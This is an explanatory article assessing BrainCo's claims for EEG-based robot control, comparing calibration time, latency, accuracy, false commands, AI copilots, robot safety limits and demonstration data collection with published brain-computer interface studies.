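The participants were also a select group. Ding and colleagues recruited 49 people, but ten withdrew because of scheduling conflicts. They excluded another 18 who did not exceed 70% accuracy on two fingers in the preliminary sessions. The remaining 21 each had about two hours of earlier BCI training. Ding and colleagues note that their results do not apply to the general population.

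The decoder may also have used signals other than those from imagined movement. Some participants reported looking at the target finger or attending to it out of the corner of their eye, and electrodes towards the back of the head contributed to the decisions. But imagined movement was probably the main source, because electrodes over the movement areas alone did about as well as the whole cap, and an equal number elsewhere did significantly worse.

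The follow-up study *Adaptive Neural Reorganization Enables Real-Time Finger-Level Robotic Control* (Ding, Karrenbach and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about beginners, because its nine participants, all stroke survivors, had never used a BCI. They spent two sessions steering a cursor, two imagining finger movements without feedback and seven using the robotic hand. By the end of training, they reached 83.54% accuracy with two fingers and 61.43% with three. The study was small and had no comparison group of healthy beginners, but it suggests that longer training can make up for inexperience.

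Grasping objects is closer to what BrainCo showed. *Robotic Grasping and Placement Controlled by EEG-Based Hybrid Visual and Motor Imagery* (2026) describes a robot that picks up the object its user pictures and puts it where the user chooses by imagining a movement. The decoders were trained on earlier recordings and not retrained for live use. They identified the pictured object 40.23% of the time and the placement 62.59% of the time. If the two kinds of error were independent, even a flawless robot would have succeeded only about 25% of the time. The actual success rate was 20.88%.

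If BrainCo's arm did better than that, the reason could be an easier paradigm, fewer commands to choose from or an experienced user. Assistance from the robot can also hide weak decoding. In UCLA's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent*, a paralysed participant could complete a robot-arm task only with AI help.

### Why accuracy varies

The cortex is folded differently in every person, so the patch that controls the hand may face the scalp in one person and sideways in another. Skull thickness also varies, as do the strength and exact frequency of the brain rhythms. CSP weights that suit one user may therefore combine the readings from another user's electrodes in a way that cancels the signal.

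Ding and colleagues examined why the people they excluded in 2025 had struggled. Thirteen did poorly even when they actually moved their fingers, and their rhythm weakened much less than it did in successful users. In the other five, the rhythm weakened as expected when they moved but not when they imagined moving. They may have had a usable signal but been unable to produce it by imagination alone.

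Among the stroke survivors, slow activity at 0.5 to 4 Hz contributed most to decoding, whereas decoding for healthy users depended more on the faster rhythms. A decoder designed for healthy users would have filtered out the slow band, and widening the filter to include it improved accuracy with three fingers. Eye movements also produce slow voltages, and the published procedure for live decoding lists no step that removes them, so part of the improvement may have come from the eyes.

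The same person's signal also changes from day to day. *Memory-Augmented Online Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Motor Imagery* (2026) compares the decoder to a measuring instrument that drifts and needs recalibrating. To correct for the drift, Ding and colleagues retrained their decoder on data from the first half of each session. This improved accuracy in the second half for the experienced users but made no clear difference for the stroke survivors.

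Users may get no warning that a decoder has drifted. *EEG-Fusion* (2026) reports that motor-imagery decoders transferred to a new person can become "confident but collapsed", favouring some commands and neglecting others while still assigning high probabilities to their answers. A robot controlled by such a decoder might turn left whatever the user imagined, while the software continued to show high confidence.

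### Ten minutes to control

Much current research aims to shorten calibration or do without it. One common technique, Euclidean alignment, adjusts each person's EEG before it reaches the decoder. The software averages the covariance matrices of a user's trials to get R, then transforms each trial X into R^(−1/2)X. Afterward, every user's data has the same average spread and the same average relationship between electrodes, so a decoder trained on other people's data is more likely to work. The user has to supply some EEG but does not have to say what they were imagining.

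*Online Adaptation via Dual-Stage Alignment and Self-Supervision* (2025) combines alignment with a decoder that continues to learn during use. After each trial, the decoder updates itself as if its prediction were correct, giving uncertain predictions less weight. Across five datasets, average accuracy rose by 4.9% for SSVEP and 3.6% for motor imagery. These gains are useful, but they won't enable someone who cannot control the system to do so. Because the decoder learns from its own predictions, it also risks reinforcing mistakes, especially when it assigns high confidence to wrong predictions.

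Visual paradigms are more advanced. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Calibration-Free c-VEP BCIs* (2026) studies c-VEP, a relative of SSVEP in which each light flashes in its own irregular code instead of at a steady rate. The original experiment needed 672 seconds of calibration, just over 11 minutes. A pretrained model with no calibration was right 71.8% of the time with one second of EEG and 94.3% of the time with five seconds, leaving out one participant. Users can therefore skip calibration if they accept a few extra seconds per command. On a second dataset, adding a small amount of calibration data improved the model significantly.

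Given these figures, BrainCo's ten-minute claim is believable for SSVEP with dry electrodes. With basic CCA, the software needs no calibration data, so most of the ten minutes can go to putting on the headset and checking the contacts. Calibration could also fit within the limit. Zhang and colleagues recorded 32 nine-second trials from each user, just under five minutes without breaks, and part of that was for controlling the arm's speed.

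Published evidence falls well short of showing that most newcomers could get dependable control through motor imagery in ten minutes. The preliminary session of imagined finger movements at Carnegie Mellon works out at about 75 minutes of trials. Same-day retraining for two fingers used about 13 minutes of data, even though participants already had a working decoder. *When Should Deployed BCI Decoders Adapt?* tests a smaller update with about 40 labelled trials, which would take under five minutes at seven seconds a trial, but it also starts from an earlier calibration session. Limb movements are easier to tell apart than finger movements, so a newcomer might get some control over two commands in ten minutes.

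### Information transfer rate

Accuracy alone is a poor basis for comparing systems, because it says nothing about the number of options or the time each choice takes. Researchers combine all three in the information transfer rate. One selection conveys this many bits:

B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1−P) log₂((1−P)/(N−1))

Here N is the number of options and P is the accuracy. The first term is the information in an error-free selection, which is two bits for four options. The other two terms subtract the information lost to errors. A selection from four options conveys about 1.37 bits at 90% accuracy and about 0.64 at 70%. Multiplying B by 60 and dividing by the seconds per selection gives bits per minute.

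| System | Options | Accuracy | Seconds per selection | Bits per selection | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4 | 90% | 2 | 1.37 | 41 |
| Worked example | 4 | 70% | 2 | 0.64 | 19 |
| Ding and colleagues, two fingers | 2 | 80.56% | 3 | 0.29 | 5.8 |
| Ding and colleagues, three fingers | 3 | 60.61% | 3 | 0.22 | 4.5 |

The finger rates are calculated here from average accuracy and leave out the two-second pause between trials. By this measure, adding a third finger reduced the information conveyed, because the extra errors removed more information than the extra option added. Each two-finger selection conveyed less than a third of a bit, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

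The formula assumes that users want every option equally often and that errors fall evenly on the wrong ones, neither of which is quite true of a robot. It also counts only the information lost to an error, not any harm the error might cause. With a menu of four and the accuracies from the calibration-free system, one-second selections at 71.8% give about 42 bits a minute, while five-second selections at 94.3% give only about 19. Someone typing might still prefer the faster version because they can delete a wrong letter, but someone asking a robot for hot coffee would want the slower, more accurate one.

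BrainCo has published none of the formula's three inputs. Even if it had, comparing them with those of other systems would take some care, because the field has no standard way of testing continuous control, as Xu and colleagues point out.

### Under 200 milliseconds

BrainCo's speed claim, taken literally, means the robot responds less than a fifth of a second after the user forms an intention. The physics of EEG makes this hard to believe.

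A 200-millisecond window contains only two cycles of a 10 Hz rhythm. A motor-imagery decoder has to judge whether imagined movement has weakened that rhythm, but the rhythm's strength also fluctuates constantly for other reasons, and two cycles are far too few to tell the difference. This is why Ding and colleagues use one second, and *When Should Deployed BCI Decoders Adapt?* uses a two-second window, from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds after the cue.

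SSVEP has a related limit. As a rule, a recording window can separate two frequencies if they differ by at least one cycle over its length, so a 200-millisecond window can separate frequencies at least 5 Hz apart. It could just distinguish lights flickering at 7 and 12 Hz, but not at 7 and 8 Hz. Zhang and colleagues also ignore the first 140 milliseconds after the lights start flickering, because the visual system takes about that long to respond. If the 200 milliseconds started when the user looked at the light, 60 milliseconds would be left for recording, decoding and moving the arm.

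A decoder can beat the 5 Hz rule to some extent if it has learned the exact shape and timing of a user's response to each light, because it can then use more than frequency. In 2018 Masaki Nakanishi and colleagues reported a 40-key keyboard that, after calibration, needed about 0.3 seconds of flicker per key, plus half a second for the user to find the next key. Even that system, which was built for speed, took several times as long as BrainCo's figure. A P300 system cannot match that figure, because the brain wave it relies on arrives about 300 milliseconds after the flash.

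BrainCo must therefore be measuring something narrower or using a signal that the launch texts do not describe. The company has not defined the figure, so what follows is inference.

The most likely meaning is processing time, the delay between when a window of EEG data is full and when the command goes out or the robot starts to move. An ordinary computer can filter and classify a second of EEG in a few milliseconds, which leaves plenty of time for the Wi-Fi link and the robot's controller. Notebookcheck's description and the specification of BrainCo's earlier robotic hand are both roughly consistent with this interpretation.

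The figure could instead be an update interval. The Carnegie Mellon system makes a new decision every 125 milliseconds, so its developers could truthfully advertise updates in "under 200 milliseconds". They report a latency of one second because a user waits that long for the first response. The update interval affects how smoothly a robot can follow a changing command, but it is a poor guide to how soon the robot will start.

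The third possibility is that the figure covers the whole path from intention to movement, which is how most readers would understand TNW's phrase "the whole loop". This is the most impressive meaning and the least likely. If the system works like the one at Carnegie Mellon, the user waits about a second for the window to fill with signals reflecting the new intention, then perhaps a tenth of a second for processing, and then for the arm to start moving. BrainCo's figure could be accurate for the processing alone, and the robot could still take more than a second to respond.

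Developers of implants often state more clearly where their delay measurements start and end. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Breakthrough in BMI tech aids paralyzed patients* (2025) reports a delay of under 100 milliseconds for an implanted system, measured from when the neural signal is acquired to when the external device executes the command. Implants have stronger signals and can work with shorter stretches of them. But they can also be slow, and Ding and colleagues cite two implanted finger decoders with delays of about 1.17 and 1.5 seconds.

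Completing a task takes even longer. In *A Novel Brain-Computer Interface Architecture* (2025), three people used EEG to control a robotic hand and took 6, 11 and 19 seconds to close it into a fist. Their system estimated finger force continuously, so its times aren't directly comparable with those of an arm that grasps on command. But users care about how long it takes to get the cup into the gripper, and a short processing delay is a small part of that time.

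BrainCo could settle the question by filming the arm next to a screen that shows when the user receives an instruction. The time from the instruction to the first movement would include the user's reaction time, which researchers could measure separately by having the user press a button.

### Commands nobody gave

Most published accuracies come from trials in which the user is trying to give a command. Outside the laboratory, people spend most of their time doing other things, such as talking, looking around or daydreaming, while the decoder continues to analyse their EEG.

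Even a low error rate can produce frequent false commands. A system with a 200-millisecond update interval makes five decisions a second. If it mistook rest for a command 1% of the time, it would send the robot a false command every 20 seconds on average, or about 180 times an hour while the user was resting.

The Carnegie Mellon studies could not measure how often this would happen, because their decoder had no "rest" option and some finger always moved during the feedback period. This design is sensible for studying whether EEG can distinguish fingers, but it would keep a prosthetic hand constantly moving.

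One remedy is to raise the probability required to trigger a command. Requiring 90% instead of 60% will filter out more noise, but the system will also miss more real commands, and the user will have to hold the thought or stare at the light for longer. The threshold is only as reliable as the decoder's probability estimates, and the collapsed decoders in *EEG-Fusion* show how badly those estimates can fail with a new user.

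Another way to reduce false commands is to wait for several decisions in a row to agree. Requiring two would cut false commands from one every 20 seconds to about one every 33 minutes if the errors were independent, but they are not, because the windows overlap. With a one-second window, a single burst of jaw noise affects about five consecutive decisions, and all five may produce the same wrong command. To get a second decision from entirely new data, the system has to wait for the window to refill, which adds a full second.

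Smoothing is a gentler version of the same idea. Ding and colleagues add part of the previous result to each new one:

P′ₜ = αP′ₜ₋₁ + Pₜ

They then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose α is 0.8, the running result is 90% thumb, and a new window comes out at 70% little finger. The smoothed result is 57% thumb, so the hand doesn't switch fingers. After a second such window, the result is 58% little finger, and the hand switches. This makes the hand steadier but delays a genuine change by one update, or 125 milliseconds. In tests with 16 people, smoothing greatly reduced switching between fingers and left overall accuracy about the same.

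Zhang and colleagues smooth the movement itself. When a new decision differs from the last one, the arm adds the new velocity to three-quarters of the old one. A single mistaken sideways command therefore only bends the arm's path, and a mistaken backward command at the same speed moves it backward at a quarter of that speed. However, deliberate changes of direction also take longer.

Designers can also have the user signal the intent to give a command separately from choosing the command, either by waking the system first or by confirming the choice afterward. If each selection takes two seconds, both methods raise the total to four. A simpler option is for the robot to accept commands only during set periods, such as the few seconds after a tone. This works well on an exhibition stand, where somebody decides when the next grasp will happen, but a person at home would have to wait for the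 tone.

Any such delay also applies to the stop command. If stopping requires one second of EEG and another second of confirmation, an arm moving at 20 centimetres a second will travel 40 centimetres before it stops.

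## How the robot carries out a command

A decoder that chooses among four commands without error gives a robot two bits of information per choice, and real decoders give less because they make errors. To pick up an apple, a robot arm has to adjust six or seven joints and a gripper many times a second, so nearly all the information in the movement must come from somewhere other than the EEG.

*NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated arm with seven joints and two gripper fingers. About every half second, its software plans 32 positions for each of these nine parts, or 288 numbers. By comparison, the two-finger decoder at Carnegie Mellon conveyed about six bits a minute.

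Some researchers try to decode the whole movement anyway. *Copilot-Assisted Second-Thought Framework for Brain-to-Robot Hand Motion Decoding* (2026) reconstructs hand paths from EEG and replays them on a simulated arm, but notes that accuracy is still a problem for most such methods. Implants do better, and people with paralysis have used them to steer robot arms. But the decoder still has to supply a new velocity at every step, and Li and colleagues point out that its errors build up along the path.

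The alternative is shared autonomy, in which the user chooses the goal and the robot works out some or all of the movement.

### Control mapping and "Neuro-Embodied-AI"

BrainCo's version of this arrangement, "Neuro-Embodied-AI", puts an AI layer between the decoder and the robot. According to BrainCo, this layer refines the intent and breaks it into steps. For example, it might break "drink" into three steps: find the cup, grasp it and bring it to the user's mouth. "Grasp the cup" hardly needs breaking down, so the Shanghai demonstration may have made little use of this layer.

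BrainCo has not published enough detail to establish what "refines" means. The layer might only check that the arm can reach the cup, or it might use a camera image to infer what the user wants when the EEG is unclear.

The control mapping also affects how much the robot does by itself. In the 网易 column's examples, "turn left" is a small movement, so the user has to watch the result and keep giving commands, while "grasp" can start a long routine that needs no further input. A researcher could map the same imagined left-hand movement to "move one centimetre left" or "clear the table". The decoder would be equally accurate either way, but clearing the table would look more impressive.

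### Picking up an apple

BrainCo has not described how its arm found and grasped the apple. Other groups have published their methods, and a typical grasp goes as follows.

The robot first needs a picture of the table. In *EEG-Driven AR-Robot System for Zero-Touch Grasping Manipulation* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the camera is on the end of the robot's arm. EEG-Graspbot, the Fudan University system in *Robotic Grasping and Placement Controlled by EEG-Based Hybrid Visual and Motor Imagery*, has a depth camera, which measures distance as well as colour, in front of the table.

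Software then finds the apple in the picture. Wang and colleagues make this easy by attaching a printed marker to every object. Newer detectors need only a word, such as "apple", and return the position of anything that matches. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) used one for its robot arm. Detection took 350 to 400 milliseconds, according to the supplement to the team's paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). That is about twice BrainCo's figure for its entire process, although a robot can locate the objects before the user chooses one.

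Only choosing the object requires brain signals. When the decoder returns the apple's label, the software looks up where the apple is.

The camera measures the apple's position relative to its own lens, but the arm needs the position relative to its base. Wang and colleagues' software multiplies three matrices, each of which holds a position and a rotation:

T(base to apple) = T(base to gripper) × T(gripper to camera) × T(camera to apple)

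The arm's joint angles give the first matrix, an earlier calibration gives the second, and the image gives the third. If only height matters, the multiplication reduces to addition. Suppose the gripper is 50 cm above the table, the camera is 5 cm above the gripper, and the top of the apple is 47 cm below the camera. The top of the apple is then 50 + 5 − 47 = 8 cm above the table. A 2 cm error in any of the three measurements would put the gripper 2 cm too high or too low.

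The software next calculates the joint angles that will bring the gripper to the apple (inverse kinematics). Wang and colleagues' arm moves quickly to a point well above the object, descends at moderate speed to a closer point and covers the last stretch slowly. It then closes the gripper and lifts the object to check the grasp. If the camera loses the marker, the system searches for it again. After an unexpected failure, the arm returns to a safe position.

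Many newer robots replace this explicit plan with a neural network trained on demonstrations. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Dossa and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing model called π0.5 to their arm. One person steered the arm with a gamepad through 410 demonstrations, which took about 90 minutes in all. The model uses three camera images and the gripper's position to plan 25 small movements. The arm carries out ten of them in 0.8 seconds, and then the model plans again. Frequent replanning helps the arm adjust if an object moves.

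The user also needs a way to correct mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' system displays the chosen command for five seconds before the robot acts, and the user can reject it by looking away. The published Fudan procedure has no such step, so if the decoder mistakes an apple for a banana, the arm reaches for the banana.

### What a precise grasp is evidence of

Once the software has the label "apple", the arm moves as it would if the user had selected the apple by pressing a button. A steady approach and a gentle grip are therefore evidence that the camera, planner and gripper work well, but not that the decoder correctly identified what the user wanted.

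The Fudan study measured decoding and grasping separately. Its arm succeeded in 89.83% of attempts to grasp apples, compared with 84.44% for oranges and 55.84% for bananas. Bananas are long and uneven, so small errors in position matter more, and the depth camera can be off by about 2%, or 4 cm at a distance of two metres. Once the system had the right position, the arm always put the fruit there. But the decoder's accuracy with the pictured fruit was 40.23%, only slightly better than the 33.3% expected from guessing, and this weakness would not be apparent to someone watching the arm lift an apple.

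The form of a command can affect how well robots that learn from demonstrations move. Li and colleagues used recordings from electrodes implanted in monkeys to tell a simulated arm which of three cubes to lift. The arm lifted the right cube in 91 of 132 scenes when the command was a simple label, and in 107 when it was a list of 128 numbers taken from inside the decoder. It never lifted the wrong cube with either type of command, so the longer code improved its grasping rather than its choice of cube.

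The format of the command helped the robot grasp, but the details of the monkeys' individual brain signals apparently did not. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing each trial's list with an average list for the chosen direction, which removed anything specific to that trial. The arm did about as well, succeeding in 83 of 102 scenes, compared with 80 with the original lists.

### How well comparable systems work

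Stanford's NOIR, which Ruohan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, combined brain signals with robot skills well before BrainCo's launch. According to *Brain-Controlled Robots Get More Versatile*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the user first selected an object on a screen through SSVEP. The user then chose one of up to four actions, such as "push", through motor imagery or by resting, and moved a cursor to the part of the object the robot should act on.

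Three people used NOIR to carry out 20 everyday tasks, including ironing a cloth and making a sandwich. The system identified objects correctly 81.2% of the time, actions 42.2% and locations 73.9%. If the errors were independent, it would have got all three right on the first attempt about a quarter of the time. Users could clench their jaw to start again. Tasks took about 20 minutes on average. The robot did most of the physical work, but the user still had to make many choices.

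UCLA's system, announced in September 2025, leaves more of the steering to the user. The decoder turns EEG into movement across the table, while software sets the arm's height. In one test, users had 40 seconds of steering time to pick up one block and put it on a target. With the AI copilot on, the arm automatically picked up or put down a block once it was within 2.54 cm of the centre of a block or target. The blocks were 12 to 14 cm apart, so users still had to steer towards the right one.

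With the AI copilot, the number of successful trials across four participants rose from 25 of 112 to 73 of 112. One participant, who was paralysed from the waist down, went from 0 to 10 of 32. The other three went from 10 to 25 of 32, from 3 to 8 of 16 and from 12 to 30 of 32. UCLA reports that the paralysed participant finished a longer task with four blocks in about six and a half minutes with AI help and could not finish it without that help.

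Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* describes an almost fourfold improvement for this participant in tasks "such as moving a computer cursor or operating a robotic arm". That ratio cannot apply to his single-block trials with the arm, because he had no successes without the copilot. The sample was also selective, because the team tested two other people with paraplegia for a day but did not continue with them after finding that their attempted leg movements changed the EEG too little.

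Wang and colleagues achieved a much higher success rate with a 14-channel consumer headset. Three people new to brain-controlled robots looked at the table through a smartphone app that overlaid a virtual block on each of three to five objects. They imagined a movement to the left or right to switch between objects, then imagined an object lifting to confirm their choice. The arm grasped the right object in 35 of 36 trials. Trials took an average of 39.9 seconds, including 15.2 seconds for the user to choose an object.

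This design tolerates decoding errors well. If the highlight moves to the cup by mistake, the user can move it back before confirming, which takes a few seconds but doesn't spoil the grasp. However, the study was very small, and the published method does not include separate recordings of eye or muscle activity, so it is hard to know how much of the control came from the brain.

Zhang and colleagues, at the Tokyo company Araya, tested 18 healthy people with an augmented-reality headset worn over an EEG cap. Users looked at an object for three seconds to select it, then imagined a left-arm movement for "Place" or a right-hand movement for "Use". With these commands, they had the robot bring them a drink and put the mug away, store a spoon in a drawer, and put a plate of food in an oven. The robot carried out 144 of 146 commands, and both failures involved putting the mug in a rack. The average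 time for a whole task ranged from 112 to 132 seconds. Zhang and colleagues label the videos of these tasks on their project page as sped up.

The EEG contributed less than the success rate suggests. Eye-tracking selected the object, so the EEG only had to distinguish between two actions. In tests on calibration data, the decoder was right 70% of the time, which conveys about 0.12 bits per choice. Accuracy rose to 86% in live use, partly because the system waited for three matching predictions in a row. Users could also look away when the wrong command appeared, and the robot would perform the other action. An attentive user could therefore get the right action every time, even if the decoder guessed at random. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that eye-tracking alone could have handled every command, but argue that dividing the work between eyes and EEG makes the system less demanding.

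The Fudan system relied much more on EEG and succeeded much less often. In live tests, four users closed their eyes and pictured an apple, a banana or an orange, then imagined moving a hand to choose between two positions. The full sequence took 107 seconds, including 55 seconds for the arm to move. The success rate was 20.88%, which may be somewhat inflated because the team excluded some decoder settings that consistently confused one fruit with another.

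| System | Live users | What the user supplied | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOIR | 3 | Object, action and location | 42.2% to 81.2% accuracy per choice | About 20 minutes per task |
| UCLA, without copilot | 4 | Steering | 25 of 112 single-block trials | Up to 40 seconds of steering |
| UCLA, with copilot | 4 | Steering, with automatic pick-up | 73 of 112 single-block trials | Up to 40 seconds of steering |
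| Wang and colleagues | 3 | One of 3 to 5 objects, then confirmation | 35 of 36 grasps | 40 seconds per grasp |
| Zhang and colleagues | 18 | Object by gaze, one of two actions by EEG | 144 of 146 robot commands | 112 to 132 seconds per task |
| EEG-Graspbot | 4 | One of three fruits and one of two positions | 20.88% of full sequences | 107 seconds per sequence |

The tasks in the table differ too much to rank the systems, but the two with near-perfect results both let users correct a wrong choice before the robot moved. If BrainCo's arm had a similar step, it could have worked reliably in front of a crowd even with a fairly poor decoder.

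### Who deserves the credit?

The practical case for assistance is strong. UCLA's paralysed participant could move blocks only with the copilot, and he had little reason to care which part of the system supplied the precision. The human body divides the work similarly. Li and colleagues note that areas of the cortex represent the goal of a reach before it begins, while other circuits handle much of the moment-to-moment control.

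But a robot that fills in missing information can fill it in wrongly. Suppose a copilot has learned that people at a certain table want the cup nine times out of ten. Today's user wants the apple, and a decoder that is right 80% of the time for either object correctly returns "apple". The copilot weighs the two options by multiplying how common each choice is by how well it fits the decoder's answer:

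Apple: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

Cup: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

The cup scores higher, so the arm fetches it even though the decoder correctly identified a different object. If the decoder returns "cup", the cup's lead is larger. This copilot would therefore always fetch the cup and be right 90% of the time, whether the headset was on or off.

Real systems have some of these features. NOIR used a model that suggested commonly chosen objects and actions for a given camera view. In some early UCLA trials, the copilot considered the arm's direction of travel as well as its distance from each block. In one of these trials the arm picked up the wrong block, but this caused a delay of only about five seconds, and the team kept the trial in its results. The University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) reports that one of the UCLA researchers expects more general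 AI models to make copilots much better at inferring intent. Such copilots would probably be more helpful, but they would also make it harder to tell how much the user had contributed.

Reading the user's intent only once keeps later noise in the brain signal from disturbing the movement, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that an error in that reading affects the whole attempt. A user who changes their mind halfway also needs some way to interrupt the movement.

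Users' reports that they felt in control are not enough to show that they were. Wang and colleagues' participants rated their sense of control at 6 out of 7, and they may well have been right. But someone who wants an apple and receives one is likely to feel in control even if the robot would have fetched it anyway.

### Replacing the brain signal

Researchers can measure the user's contribution by running the same task in four conditions:

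| | Assistance on | Assistance off |
|---|---|---|
| User's brain signal | How well the whole system works | What the user can do alone |
| Random signal | What the robot achieves without the user | What chance achieves |

Assistance is clearly useful if it raises success from 20% to 70% with the user's signal. If the assisted robot reaches 65% with a random signal, the user is adding very little, but if it reaches only 10%, the system depends heavily on the user.

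UCLA compared assistance on and off, and the supplement reports only those two conditions for the single-block task. The team did check whether the decoder was relying on eye movements. During training, it placed the prompt for each movement at unrelated positions on the screen, so that looking at the prompt would not reveal the correct movement. The decoder's internal signals did not reliably indicate where the prompt was, which suggests that the decoder was not using eye movements.

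In the "sham" condition of Wang and colleagues' study, the virtual blocks swayed in directions unrelated to the decoded commands. Accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 96.9% when the blocks moved in the matching direction. This tested whether the display helped the user. The brain signal still came from the user, so the comparison does not show what the robot would have done without that signal.

If the Fudan system had chosen at random, it would have picked the right fruit a third of the time and the right position half the time. According to the published figures, the arm completed 76.11% of its grasps. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimated success rate of about 13%. The system achieved 20.88%, so the users' EEG seems to have added about eight percentage points.

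For systems like this one, comparing against the random signal is more informative than switching assistance off. A decoder that only distinguishes three fruits cannot steer an arm, so the success rate without the robot's help would be zero, however good the decoder was.

To test whether the brain signal mattered, Li and colleagues replaced it with a real recording made when the monkey was reaching in a different direction, and left the scene and the robot's software unchanged. They didn't use pure electrical noise because it might have made the robot freeze, which would make the real signal look important for the wrong reason. They had also trained the robot on each arrangement of cubes three times, with a different cube as the target each time, so the robot could not tell which cube was the target from the scene alone.

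The robot lifted the intended cube in 27 of 30 scenes with the correct recording and in none with the substitute. In 14 scenes the substitute pointed to an empty spot, so failure was certain. In the other 16 it pointed to another cube, which the robot lifted in 13 scenes, and in the remaining three it lifted nothing. This is very good evidence that the brain signal determined the choice, though the recordings came from implants and no live user took part.

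BrainCo could run a similar test with a cup and an apple. Before each attempt, someone would toss a coin to choose the object and show the result only to the demonstrator. In some attempts, the software would secretly replace the live EEG with an earlier recording made for the other object. If the arm followed the recording, the headset's signal was controlling the choice, although that signal could still have come from the eyes or jaw. The test would need many attempts, because guessing between two objects would produce two correct choices in a row a quarter of the time, but ten in a row only about once in a thousand.

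### Connecting different robots

A decoder can output the same label for every type of robot that BrainCo lists as compatible, but almost every step after that has to change to suit the robot.

A translator must first convert the platform's command into a format the robot accepts. Formats can differ even for the same machine. Li et al. and Zhang et al. both use arms made by the German company Franka, but one team's software sends target positions for the joints and gripper fingers, while the other's sends small changes in the gripper's position and angle, plus a command to open or close it.

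The robot also needs a model of its own body. Wang and colleagues' software accounts for the length of the gripper, so fitting a longer one without updating that length would drive the fingers into the table. Moving a fixed camera requires recalibrating it. A learned skill may need new demonstrations for a new arm. Zhang and colleagues had to record 90 minutes of demonstrations even for their own arm.

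Some commands don't transfer from one type of robot to another. Most robot dogs have no hand, so "grasp" would have to mean something else or nothing. A humanoid can grasp, but reaching forward shifts its weight, so it also has to keep its balance.

BrainCo's claim of compatibility may therefore mean only that the platform sends commands to software provided by the robot's manufacturer, which would spare researchers some tedious programming. It could also mean that the platform supplies the skills, so that a newly connected arm could find and pick up an apple. According to the launch texts, "the robot's own systems" handle physical execution, which suggests the first meaning. A laboratory whose arm has no grasping skill would probably have to add one.

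### Safety limits on the robot

EEG decoders make mistakes often enough that a robot has to be safe whatever command it receives. The safety limits should be built into the robot's own controller, so that they still work if the decoder fails or the Wi-Fi connection drops.

The UCLA team confined its arm to an area of the table about 62 cm wide and 45 cm deep. After each attempt to pick up or put down a block, the arm had to wait five seconds before starting another, so a burst of false commands could not set off a rapid series of grasps. In some early trials with the paralysed participant, the team also capped the arm's speed at 4 cm a second.

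Zhang and colleagues' robot worked beside the user's face, so it needed limits that responded to its movement. They used a control barrier function, a rule that slows a robot as it approaches a boundary. If h is the distance to the boundary, a simple version of the rule is:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is how fast the distance is changing, and α sets how fast the arm may approach the boundary from a given distance. With α at 1 per second, an arm 10 cm from the boundary can approach at no more than 10 cm a second, and at 2 cm it must slow to 2 cm a second. If a command would break this rule, the controller changes the movement just enough to obey it. The same system keeps the arm away from positions where the joints would have to move very fast to move the gripper slightly.

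Their robot could not detect when it had failed at a task, so the team added a timer that reset it after 40 seconds. That is far too long if an arm is pressing against somebody. A robot near people also needs limits on force and an emergency stop that does not depend on the headset. An employee can press the stop button on an exhibition stand, but a paralysed person alone at home might not be able to, so the arm would have to stop by itself when it met unexpected resistance.

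## Recording brain signals to train robots

Many robots learn to pick things up by training on recorded demonstrations. At the same booth in Shanghai, BrainCo launched a system for recording such demonstrations, separate from its brain-control platform. The company's English release calls the new system the Embodied AI Data Collection Solution, while the Chinese name means roughly "data-collection matrix for dexterous manipulation". Only English-language sources mention that it records brain signals.

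### The robot, the glove and the hand

雷峰网's *WRC 2026*, a report from the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August, describes the system's sources as a pyramid. A wheeled robot with two arms is at the top, and RevoHuman, an exoskeleton glove for human demonstrators, is in the middle. First-person video from a headband called RevoEgo and simulated data form the base.

The wheeled robot records camera images, touch and its own movement at the same time, according to A5创业网's *WRC2026丨脑机接口融合具身智能，探索人机交互新可能* (2026). The article also calls the Beijing show the brain-control platform's first live demonstration with a humanoid, so the humanoid Stuff described in July almost certainly appeared only on video.

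RevoHuman lets people work with their own hands. According to *Securities Daily*, its frame sits to the side to interfere as little as possible with natural movement. The glove records the hand's pose, touch and the view from the wrist. In Beijing, BrainCo mainly showed the glove with the wheeled robot, which suggests that operators can also use the glove to steer the robot's hands. The launch texts contain almost nothing about the simulation.

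The wheeled robot uses BrainCo's Revo 3 hand, which has 21 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements. According to the Hangzhou government's *BrainCo releases Revo 3 dexterous hand* (2026), touch sensors cover the whole palm and have a resolution of 0.01 newtons, about the weight of one gram. The fingertips also detect when their surface deforms by about 0.13 millimetres. The fingers give way when pushed, which makes the hand safer around people. BrainCo's brochure lists a pinch force of 20 newtons and 500 control updates a second. All of these specifications come from BrainCo.

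### Does the system record EEG?

The English release says the system "also captures EEG data from the human operator" and calls this crucial. Wessling repeated the claim without adding evidence.

The Chinese accounts do not confirm that the system records EEG. The *Securities Daily* and 紫牛新闻 reports list what the glove records and do not mention EEG. The two August articles describe the data system but do not mention EEG either. A5创业网 ends its list of what the wheeled robot records with "and other" information, which could include EEG, but this would be an odd way to present the system's most distinctive feature.

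BrainCo may be planning the feature or offering it only to some customers, or the English release may have merged descriptions of the two products. According to TechNode, the brain-control platform itself is meant to generate data for training human-robot interaction systems. Such data would pair EEG with commands, which is useful for training a decoder but would not teach a robot a physical task such as folding a towel. None of the accounts describes an operator wearing an EEG headset and the glove together, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

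### Why robots are short of data

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but robots had no similar archive of finger positions and grip forces, so companies have to create one. China Daily (2026) reported that one of the largest crowds at a technology fair in Fuzhou watched a worker in a virtual-reality headset teach a robot to pick up a paper cup. 雷峰网's reporter saw more than twice as many data-collection devices in Beijing as the year before.

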